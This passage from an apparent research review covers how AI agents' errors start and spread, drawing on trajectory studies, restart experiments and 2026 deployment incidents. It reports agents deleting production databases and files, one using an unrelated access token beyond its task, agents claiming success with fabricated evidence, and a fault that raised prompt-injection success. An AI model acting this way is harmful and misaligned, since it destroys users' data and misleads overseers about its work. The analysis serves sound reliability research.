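Recovery by the agent was possible only in AgentDojo, a test with several turns per task, and it was much less common there. Of the runs with a malformed tool call, Qwen3.6-27B completed 24.4%, Qwen3.8-27B completed 25.9%, and Granite4.1-30B completed 3.3%. In the successful runs, the agent either saw that its intended change hadn't happened or compared its call with the tool's specification, and then tried again.

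Sometimes a damaged model repeated one token until it reached the output limit, which Rubey and colleagues call a token storm. No run recovered from one, partly because AgentDojo ends a run after a turn with no valid action. Damaged runs used 38% more output tokens on average, but runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the increase, so little of it came from agents repairing their mistakes.

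A few faults produced well-formed actions that were wrong, such as misreading a number, changing a transaction without justification or sending a warning to the wrong person. Rubey and colleagues give examples but do not say how common such errors are.

A two-bit fault in a model can make an agent more likely to obey malicious instructions. AgentDojo hides such instructions in material the agent reads, like messages, and measures how often the agent obeys them. On average, random faults hardly changed this rate. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had led Qwen3.6-27B to obey an attack and tested the damaged model on every AgentDojo task. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and on tasks in the workplace chat app Slack they succeeded 92% of the time, up from 57%. The damaged model completed its ordinary tasks slightly more often than before, so testing only those tasks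 would have missed the problem. Rubey and colleagues chose this fault because of its effect, so the result doesn't show what a two-bit fault usually does.

### How far an error travels

If each agent in a group either shrinks or enlarges the errors it receives, measurements of the individual agents might predict how errors spread through the whole group. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this with a model called REPA. They ran each question with and without a planted error, and scored how much each agent's input and output changed. The scores ran from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and made-up claims. They then fitted a simple rule for each agent:

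change in output = *M* × change in input

*M* is a matrix because one kind of error in the input can lead to another kind in the output. A similar matrix describes how the original error and earlier agents' messages combine in an agent's input. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying these matrices along each route through the group and adding the products.

If there is only one kind of error, each matrix is a single number. Suppose three agents in a row pass on 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2 times the change they receive. The final answer then changes by 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.48 times the original error, so the error shrinks by about half even though the last agent enlarges it. If the error also reaches the answer by a second route, which adds 0.3, the total is 0.78.

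Yu and colleagues tested REPA on question-answering tasks, with three Qwen models and six ways of connecting the agents. REPA's ranking of these set-ups by sensitivity to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. A direct regression averaged 0.47. The spread of errors therefore seems fairly predictable from how each agent responds.

REPA predicts how much an answer changes, not how likely a task is to fail. The numbers in its matrices can't be negative, so errors from two agents can add up in the model but never cancel out. The tests involved answering questions, so they don't cover errors that alter files or accounts.

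An error may also spread differently when steps depend on a longer chain of earlier results. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper for a May 2027 conference, varied this dependency depth in a puzzle. They tracked how errors in the agent's picture of the puzzle diverged between paired runs, and compared exponential and power-law descriptions of the growth. Exponential growth multiplies the gap between runs by a fixed factor with each step, while power-law growth does so with each doubling of the number of steps, which is slower in the long run.

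At a depth of one, exponential growth was the better description for about 87% of the pairs. Power-law growth was better for 67% at a depth of two, and for at least two-thirds at every greater depth tested. Deeper dependence therefore changed how errors grew, but the gap levelled off in all cases. Some levelling off was inevitable because a finite puzzle limits how wrong an agent can be. The shape of the curve doesn't show which depth did the most harm by the end of the run.

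Song and Cai's results also suggest that a strong effect in an experiment with planted problems may be much weaker in ordinary use. In a 64-step version of the puzzle, they raised the pressure on the agent from outside, and the level of pressure predicted which runs would collapse with a score of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In τ-bench Retail, a test of customer-service agents, they used naturally occurring signs of strain to predict later errors and scored only 0.616. The difficulty of the task predicted those errors about as well. The two tests differ in more than whether the pressure was natural, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

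Experiments with planted errors can make recovery look easier or harder than it is. An agent may be less likely to question a mistake that its own reasoning produced than one from outside, in which case these experiments would overstate recovery. They can also understate it, depending on where researchers put the error. An error in the last handoff of a chain, after all the tool use has finished, leaves almost no chance of recovery.

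## Where errors begin and how they spread in recorded runs

Researchers don't insert the mistakes in recorded runs, so they have to read each run afterwards and decide which steps were wrong. Three teams published studies of this kind between July and November 2026.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,184 failed, 610 successful | 2,518, both failed and successful | 95 failed |
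| Tasks | Terminal work | Software repair, terminal work, biological data analysis | Mostly questions for groups of agents to answer |
| Models | Seven from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 or earlier |
| Who labelled the errors | Claude Opus 4.6 drafted, two people decided | People, while language models sorted the errors by type | Claude |

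The two larger studies share a data source. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from a collection published in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), and Rahman and colleagues also drew on it. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker support than it would be if their data were separate.

Li and colleagues labelled failed and successful runs differently. In failed runs, their annotators traced backwards from the failing test to the earliest decision that had led to it. In successful runs, they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reversed. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised these labels, but a "wrong" step may still mean something slightly different in the two groups. Li and colleagues also left out runs that timed out and successful runs of fewer than ten steps, so the collection lacks many of the easiest successes and some of the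 longest failures.

### Short bursts of wrong steps

Rahman and colleagues labelled every step of their software and terminal runs as correct or incorrect (they call the terminal work "computer use"). They released 1,423 of these runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. In both kinds of work, a step was more than ten times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
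|---|---|---|
| Step is wrong after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Step is wrong after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average length of a burst of wrong steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Wrong steps per run that had any | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Runs that solved the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

The burst lengths follow from the percentages. If a wrong step leads to another with probability *q*, the average burst lasts 1/(1 − *q*) steps. This gives about 1.7 steps (1/0.596) in software engineering and about 2.4 (1/0.419) in computer use.

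Some clustering would appear even if no step influenced the next, because some runs contain many wrong steps and others contain none. But wrong steps also cluster within runs. Runs averaged about 30 steps, so 7.5 wrong steps spread at random through a computer-use run would make about 24% of its steps wrong, whereas 58% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong. For software engineering, the same calculation gives about 9%, compared with an actual rate of 40% after a wrong step. One mistake may be misleading the agent into the next, but a difficult stretch of the task could also produce a cluster. So could the method of tracing failures backwards, which involves looking for wrong steps that lead to one another.

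An agent that makes a mistake is usually taking correct steps again within two or three steps, yet 81% of the computer-use runs with a mistake ended in failure. A run may contain several such bursts of mistakes, but even at 7.5 wrong steps per run, most steps are correct. If the mistakes caused these failures, much of the lasting harm must have come from wrong state that later steps reused, even though those steps were correct in themselves.

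Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent treated the lack of output as success. It then wrote page after page in the wrong directory and saw no error message for 16 steps. At step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository, the system reported that it was not in one. Writing the pages was the right thing to do, but the agent was wrong about where it was writing them.

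Errors like this often don't show in a run's last step. Rahman and colleagues report that about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step labelled correct. That figure includes runs in which annotators found no wrong step at all, which count by definition. Without them, the share is roughly 70%.

Harm can also go unnoticed in runs that succeed. A language model searched all the runs and found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files and databases. Three-quarters were irreversible, and 54% were on steps that the annotators had labelled correct. The number of solved runs that contained an irreversible, destructive action is less certain, with estimates from 3 to 14.

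### From the decisive error to the first sign

To see how long an error stays repairable, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error in each failed run and two further points:

- The **lock-in point** is the step after which the annotators saw no correct recovery.
- The **first observable sign** is the first visible evidence that something is wrong, such as an error message.

In the website run, the decisive error came at step 2, lock-in at step 6 and the first sign of failure at step 23. The fix window between the error and lock-in was therefore four steps, and the failure stayed hidden for another 17 steps after that.

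Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half were locked into failure by about step 12. Among the failed runs that showed an observable sign of the error, half had shown it by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

The medians for the decisive error and lock-in were five steps apart, but the median window for fixing the error was one step. There was no window after 39% of decisive errors, and a window of more than ten steps after 20%. An operator who intervened five steps after the decisive error would therefore be too late in more than half the runs.

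The lock-in point describes what the agent did and doesn't prove that recovery had become impossible. GPT-5, for example, could in principle have moved its web pages into the repository at step 10. Choosing the decisive error in hindsight may also favour early steps, because almost everything in a run depends on them. The two annotators agreed closely on the timing, but both started from the same draft written by a language model, which probably increased their agreement.

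Wang and colleagues also found that errors started early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 88 of their 95 runs, they could compare the step the model identified as the start of the error with the decisive step a person had previously marked. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. In 37 runs the model's step came first, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on.

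These early starting points seem to conflict with Lee's finding that successful and failed runs looked alike through the first half. Lee also found that runs that turned to unusual tools early failed no more often than runs that did so late. But Lee compared only which tools the agents called. Both results could be right, because an early mistake may change what an agent believes well before it changes what the agent does. For example, an agent with a false belief about its directory calls the same tools as one with a true belief.

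### What the first errors are

An agent's first mistake in a run is most often an error of reasoning or planning, though faulty actions are more common overall. Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort 6,967 mistakes by type. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. The model also labelled each mistake as new or inherited from an earlier one, and the share labelled new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

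Zhao and colleagues classified what triggered each decisive error.

| Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a reasonable approach but carrying it out badly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
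| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In about 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed, or could have obtained it, but used it badly. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a shared directory with sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. It got an error message that sudo could not be found, which meant only that the program was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory somewhere else.

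Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in quite different tasks. In 42% of their runs, the first error was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in another 11% the agent misread or dropped something it had seen. In 26%, an agent made up a fact, a result or a check it never carried out.

Many of these errors were small when the agent made them, in that one command or a second look would have fixed them. This is less true of the 24% of decisive errors that came from missing knowledge, because an agent that doesn't know how a tool works can't necessarily fix the error by checking its last step.

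The kinds of error also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built the HORIZON benchmark by lengthening tasks, either inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The agents succeeded less often as tasks grew longer, and failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, came to dominate. A language model assigned the causes, and the researchers compared its judgments with people's on only 40 runs, so the general trend is more reliable than the share of any one cause.

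### Noticing an error and repairing it

Errors are common in successful runs too. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of them. If every failed run also contained an error, about 27% of runs with errors still succeeded. Rahman and colleagues reported a recovery rate of 30.5% across all their tasks and 19% in computer use.

The studies behind these similar rates disagree about what counts as an error. Rahman and colleagues took their computer-use tasks from Terminal-Bench, which Zhao and colleagues also used, and many of the runs were the same. Yet Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in only 23% of the successful computer-use runs, under a stricter labelling rule that excludes many slips. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study labelled errors.

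In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

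Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of these runs, but no response completely removed the wrong state. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief, and the same problem returned in another form. Since every run in the sample had failed, these results don't show how often repairs fail. The early error may not explain every failure, because in 55% of the longer runs, which came from a system called Magentic-One, the harness produced the final answer after a content filter had stopped the agent.

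Zhao and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones. Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts lasted 12.

This suggests that runs recover because agents respond to errors, but signs of error may also be easier to respond to on easy tasks. Rahman and colleagues measured something slightly different, whether the agent acknowledged its first mistake, and found that this made little difference to recovery, evidently because acknowledging a mistake is much easier than finding its cause. In software engineering, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had acknowledged the mistake. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of runs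 when they had acknowledged it and 16% when they had not.

Only 18% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied stopped quickly after lock-in. In 24%, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after lock-in. Agents claimed success with made-up evidence in 26% of failed runs, and in 84% of those the fabrication began at or after lock-in. An early error can therefore lead to a false report to the user as well as an unfinished task.

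Giving agents more steps helped only up to a limit. When Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of steps, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 30% with 20 steps to 38% with 40, then levelled off at about 42% from 100 steps onwards. GPT-5 gained nothing after 40 steps.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the large difference in recovery between software engineering and computer use to feedback. In software repair, tests reveal mistakes and confirm fixes, even when the agent's own reasoning missed the problem. This explanation is plausible and fits the planted-error experiments, in which agents recovered when they had another way to get the correct information. But the computer-use tasks also seem to have been harder, since roughly half of the computer-use runs with no labelled mistake failed, compared with about a quarter of the software runs.

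### Hard tasks produce both errors and failures

The same counts raise doubts about how much a first mistake contributes to failure. In software engineering, 28% of runs with a labelled mistake failed, but so did about 24% of runs without one. In computer use, the figures were 81% and about 49%. Even that larger gap may be due to task difficulty rather than the mistakes.

Comparing runs of the same model on the same task removes this problem. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for programs that try to predict failure while an agent is still working. A common score for such a predictor is the chance that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

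In their example, an agent solved one task from the Django software project in nine out of ten attempts and another in only one out of ten. A predictor that gives each run its task's failure rate, using no information from the run itself, scores 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same rating.

The same pattern appeared in 80,036 runs of a coding agent using Llama 3 models. A predictor based only on how often each model failed each task scored 0.945. Predictors based on the first five turns of a run scored 0.69 overall, but only 0.54 when comparing attempts by the same model at the same task. After 20 turns, this within-task score rose to 0.65. In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task score stayed at about 0.5 through turn 20.

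Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that their predictors could barely distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task by the first few turns. If a visible early mistake usually decided the outcome, those turns should look different. Either the outcome was often still open at that point, or the early mistakes left little trace. The predictors relied on features such as error messages, repetition and word frequencies, which would reveal little about an agent's false belief. But probes that read two models' internal activations during the first ten turns also did hardly better than guessing, with average scores of 0.51.

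Within-task scores were also lower for more capable models, ranging from 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models to below 0.5 for the two strongest. Most of the models in the annotation studies date from 2025, so failures by current agents may be harder to recognise early than those studies suggest.

A run's length can be a misleading sign of whether errors pile up as it goes on. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. Across all tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones, because harder tasks produced both longer runs and more failures. Among agents attempting the same task, the successful ones took more steps.

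### Restarting failed runs from the middle

A more direct way to find out whether a step did harm is to restart the agent just before and just after it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with two agents on software repair tasks. They rebuilt the state of a failed run after each of many steps, let the agent continue several times from there, and counted how often it succeeded. If *V*ₜ is the chance of success after step *t*, the loss at that step is

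Δₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ

A failed run ends with no chance of success, so its losses, minus any gains along the way, equal its starting chance. Suppose an agent starts with a 60% chance of success, slips gradually to 50%, falls to 10% at step 10 and later fails. Step 10 accounts for 40 of the 60 points lost, or two-thirds. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half the loss, and erosion otherwise.

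The researchers restarted 47 failed runs of the Qwen3.6-27B agent a total of 15,576 times. Four language models had marked the first mistake in these runs, using Rahman and colleagues' definition. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. Only 4 of the 95 different steps tested lowered it by 20 percentage points or more. A person also labelled some of the runs, and the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten steps tested from those labels.

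These results cast doubt on the idea that the first visible mistake usually decides a run, but they don't rule out smaller effects. The estimates used as few as 16 restarts on either side of a step, and with that few, a true loss of ten points would show up as no loss about a third of the time. Some of the marked steps also came when the run already had no chance of success, so they could not lower it further. And most of the labels came from language models, so the test is weaker evidence about the careful human labels in the larger studies.

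Both cliffs and erosion occurred, but about two-thirds of the marked steps were in runs that eroded, which suggests that erosion was more common. In those runs, the agent's chance of success fell a little at a time. There may be no single small error that grew into the failure, and correcting any one step might not prevent the failure.

### Failures that were likely from the start

All of these restarted runs came from tasks that the agent solved in only some attempts, but many failures happen on tasks that an agent never solves. Shen and colleagues ran the Qwen agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it failed all eight attempts on 28 of them. Those 28 tasks produced 224 failures, about 58% of the total. So at most about 42% of the failures came from tasks that the agent had solved at least once, where a slip during the run might have made the difference.

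The share is even larger in Lee's data, where 1,485 of 2,286 combinations of model and task failed all three attempts and account for 85% of the failures. But three attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a task, since a model with a 20% chance of success would fail all three about half the time.

A run can also start from a bad plan or task description. In 56 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its group a garbled or different task, so the agents that did the work never received the real question and would not have produced the right answer even if they had carried out their instructions perfectly.

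Rahman and colleagues found no single first mistake in 588 of their failed runs, about 43% of the total. They say these failures built up gradually, but the absence of a labelled mistake doesn't prove this. An agent might take only reasonable steps and still fail because it doesn't know how to solve the task. Zhao and colleagues identified a decisive error in every one of their failed runs, even though many came from the same collection as Rahman's. The number of failures with a clear starting point therefore depends partly on how hard the annotators look for one.

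Small errors may also contribute to repeated failure on a task. An agent may make the same unchecked assumption in all eight attempts, and that assumption may spoil each run. In that case the problem is a persistent weakness of the model or harness, and starting again would probably reproduce the error. A correction during the run might still work if it came from a test or a person that didn't rely on the same assumption.

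## What happens in real deployments

Most of the failed runs in those studies took place in disposable test environments, so they wasted little more than computing time. A deployed agent works on files, accounts and databases that people depend on, so an error can do lasting harm even if the agent recognises it a moment later. A few incidents from 2026 are documented in enough detail to trace how the agent's first error led to the loss and whether the error grew along the way.

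### A staging problem that reached production

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that held its customers' bookings. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave the order of events in a post that weekend:

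1. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in staging, an environment for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It went looking for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
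4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

The agent's first error was choosing a destructive fix based on an unchecked assumption. Unchecked assumptions were also the most common trigger in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That answer is weaker evidence than a log, because a model will write a plausible explanation of a past action whether or not it matches what led to it.

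The guess did so much damage because the token had broad permissions. Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions, so every token could delete anything. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which lists narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project and environment. But the account concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. Both sides agree that the token used here could do far more than manage domains.

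Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions requested through its programming interface (API) took effect at once. Another customer had run into this before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

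The volume's backups seemed to have been deleted with it, so PocketOS had only a three-month-old copy. Crane restored that copy and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab says Railway eventually recovered everything, and explains that the request had made the backups look unavailable. Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours too.

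Within seconds, PocketOS had no way to reverse the loss. It later turned out that Railway could reverse it, which neither the agent nor Crane could have known at the time.

### One wrong address in a database command

In late July 2026, an agent emptied a live database with a command meant only to compare database structures. Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"), retells the developer's Reddit post about the incident. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website, hosted at Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

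The agent was using Prisma, a tool that records a database's structure as a series of changes called migrations. To work out what the structure should be, Prisma can replay all the migrations in a spare "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared because the old migrations had never included them.

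This error was small at the time, just one address in the wrong field of one command. Prisma's manual warned against using the same address twice, but the software did not enforce the rule. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because that database is supposed to be disposable. Madden, who leads Prisma's engineering team, argues that such incidents are failures of tools, not agents. Madden is also promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but the point about the design holds.

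A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July and records that most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt. Some of it came from backups and the rest from other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site.

Another company had already made the same mistake. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July, describes an agent working in a temporary copy of the company's code. Someone had left a file with production credentials there after an earlier debugging session. The agent picked up the credentials without looking for them, then ran the same Prisma command with the production address as both the database to inspect and the shadow database.

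Wisp's report is unusually good evidence because it quotes the agent's session log, written as the events happened. Just before running the command, the agent wrote that it would make "Read-only checks only". Just after, it reported that production was "completely healthy" and that it had changed nothing. The problem came to light when a returning user got a new account. Engineers then found that the tables were newly created rather than emptied, which pointed to Prisma. They searched nearly 2,000 session logs for the command and found that it had run at 14:32:39, 72 seconds before the first new account appeared.

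The two agents made the same error, but only one noticed. The command gives no error message when it wipes the wrong database, so noticing may have depended on what each agent looked at next. Kraishan's agents also had trouble noticing wrong results that looked plausible.

### A cleanup script and 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds. According to Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written its own cleanup script, which failed to recognise certain links. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies these links as junctions, which make one folder appear inside another. A script that treats a junction as an ordinary folder can delete the contents of the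 folder it points to.

The first error was in the script and did no harm until the agent ran it. Before then, someone could have caught it by reading the script or trying it on a few test folders. Once running, the script deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in usefully.

The script also damaged the project's local Git data, the record of earlier versions that developers normally use to restore lost files. Git usually keeps this record inside the project folder, so a script with permission to delete the files can often delete their history too. PocketOS had a similar problem with backups stored on the same volume as the data. It is unclear how much the Windows developer recovered, and that developer's report is the only source for the case.

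OpenAI has confirmed a comparable fault in GPT-5.6. The model wiped users' home directories "in a handful" of cases, according to the news site The Decoder. On many systems, the variable HOME holds the location of the user's personal files. The model tried to point HOME at a temporary directory but deleted the user's real home directory. This happened only when users had given the model full access and it ran outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that would have contained the damage.

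### The television season

One widely repeated case from October 2026 probably involved no agent. Several articles, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, were based on a story in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. Gil (2026) explains in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*.

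The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. But its investigation blamed human error and found that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again.

TV4 has a reputation to protect, but its explanation, a staff mistake and a failed backup, is also embarrassing. A named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, and there is no public log to check the account against. The case therefore shouldn't count as an agent failure. If TV4 is right, it is a useful comparison, because a person caused the same kind of loss in the same way, through a single deletion with no working backup.

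### Slow growth or long reach

In each of the incidents that did involve an agent, one action did nearly all the damage. The PocketOS incident comes closest to a chain, since a guess led the agent to search for a token, which it then used to delete the company's records. Even there, nothing outside the agent changed until the deletion. The guess did not become more wrong along the way, but the token gave the agent enough access to delete the records.

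The same errors would have cost much less with narrower access.

| Case | What the agent could reach | A narrower alternative | Probable result of the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The whole Railway account | A token for staging only | Railway refuses the request |
| Supabase website | The live database | A separate test database | The test database is empty |
| Wisp | Production, through leftover credentials | A database on the developer's machine | The local database is empty |
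| Windows project | The real files and their Git data | A copy in a sandbox | The copy is gone |

Wisp states explicitly that without the leftover file, the same command would have hit a local database and done no damage. The other three results are inferences, and nobody has rerun those incidents to check them.

The Supabase agent emptied a working database with a single command. The three-state model has no direct transition from clean to failed, and a better recovery rate would have made little difference here.

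At least one report describes an agent making things worse while trying to repair a mistake. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent trying to undo an error mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted everything in it. Abdelwahab claims more generally that agents tend to keep going after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. That is an impression from a company whose API had just deleted a customer's database, and the Supabase agent, which stopped and admitted its mistake, is a counterexample.

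### How long errors stay unnoticed

People noticed the largest losses quickly, because an empty database is hard to miss when a business or website runs on it. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and the Supabase developer learned of the loss from the agent itself.

An error can last much longer when its effects fall on someone else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went unnoticed for about two months. The police could not have known that it came from a test of an AI model, and nothing on Anthropic's side stopped working. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a more convincing one could have occupied detectives for weeks before anyone thought to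 withdraw it.

This difference in delay also affects which incidents become public. People post about a deleted database within days, but when an agent bases a week of analysis on a misread column, nobody may ever find the error in the resulting report. The known incidents are therefore mostly fast and destructive, and they are very weak evidence on whether slow growth is rare in deployment.

### What rates exist

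Companies publish few figures on how often their agents succeed at real work, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives an estimate for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The company's agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

That is a large improvement in seven months, but it is well below what the time horizons predict. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working week should complete a three-hour task about 95% of the time if its hazard is constant, or about 86% of the time on the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. OpenAI's researchers may hand over vaguer tasks than benchmarks include, and their agents may not be the ones with the longest horizons. Completing a task without any help is also a demanding standard. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about using benchmark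 horizons to decide how long to leave an agent alone.

A completion rate can't show how many runs contained errors. The other 54% of tasks were not all disasters, or even errors, since an agent that stops to ask a sensible question has not completed its task unaided. Some of the successful runs surely contained errors that the agent repaired, as most of the successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' collection did.

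The only evidence on actions that users did not ask for is a comparison between two models. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, that GPT-5.6 took or attempted such actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the absolute rates were low.

Many deployed agents have had little opportunity to let an error grow, because people intervene after a few steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. People may allow more steps now that models have improved. A ten-step limit should help a good deal against errors that build up slowly, but it doesn't stop a single destructive command unless the person happens to intervene just before it. The Windows script shows how much an agent can do in one step.

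### What incident reports leave out

The security company Cyera has collected 188 cases of damage by AI agents. Cyera sells data protection, so it benefits from a long list, and the television story shows how easily such a list could include a case that involved no agent. The collection is most useful for finding first-hand accounts.

Even a perfect list of 188 cases wouldn't give a failure rate without the total number of runs. About one run in 5,300 did damage if there were a million runs, and about one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. Nobody outside the companies that run the models knows which is closer, and many losses on private machines are never listed.

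Several reports of one incident may also all rely on a single post, so a detail that appears in every report may come from only one witness. The AI Incident Database's three reports on the Supabase case are the developer's own post and two write-ups. One write-up dates the event to early August, although Antipov and Madden had both written about it by 30 July.

People who write first-hand accounts usually have something at stake too. Crane was considering legal action, Railway was defending its product, and Madden was launching a product. Their accounts are fairly convincing where they agree, for example that the PocketOS token was too powerful. A public log would do more to resolve their disagreements than another statement would.

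Posts about agent failures are poor evidence of how often small errors grow, because they leave out the errors that did no damage. Agents presumably pick the wrong address or misread a folder many times for each database they destroy, and usually they get an error message, hit a permission limit or notice the mistake in time. The only trace of a near miss at a company may be a line in a log that nobody has had a reason to read. Benchmark logs are a better place to count these cases because they keep the uneventful runs along with the destructive ones.

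## How well models and people find the first mistake

People can't read the log of every run that agents now produce, so researchers have tested whether language models can check runs instead. A checker could detect that a finished run failed, locate the run's first mistake, or raise an alarm while there is still time to save the run. These are different tasks, because a model may detect a failed test at the end of a run without identifying which step broke the code, and a mistake that is obvious in hindsight may have looked sensible at the time.

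### Telling that a run failed

Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark from their labelled runs. It tests detection and location with a single question. A language model acting as judge reads a whole run and gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Any answer other than −1 counts as a claim that the run failed. The six judges included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

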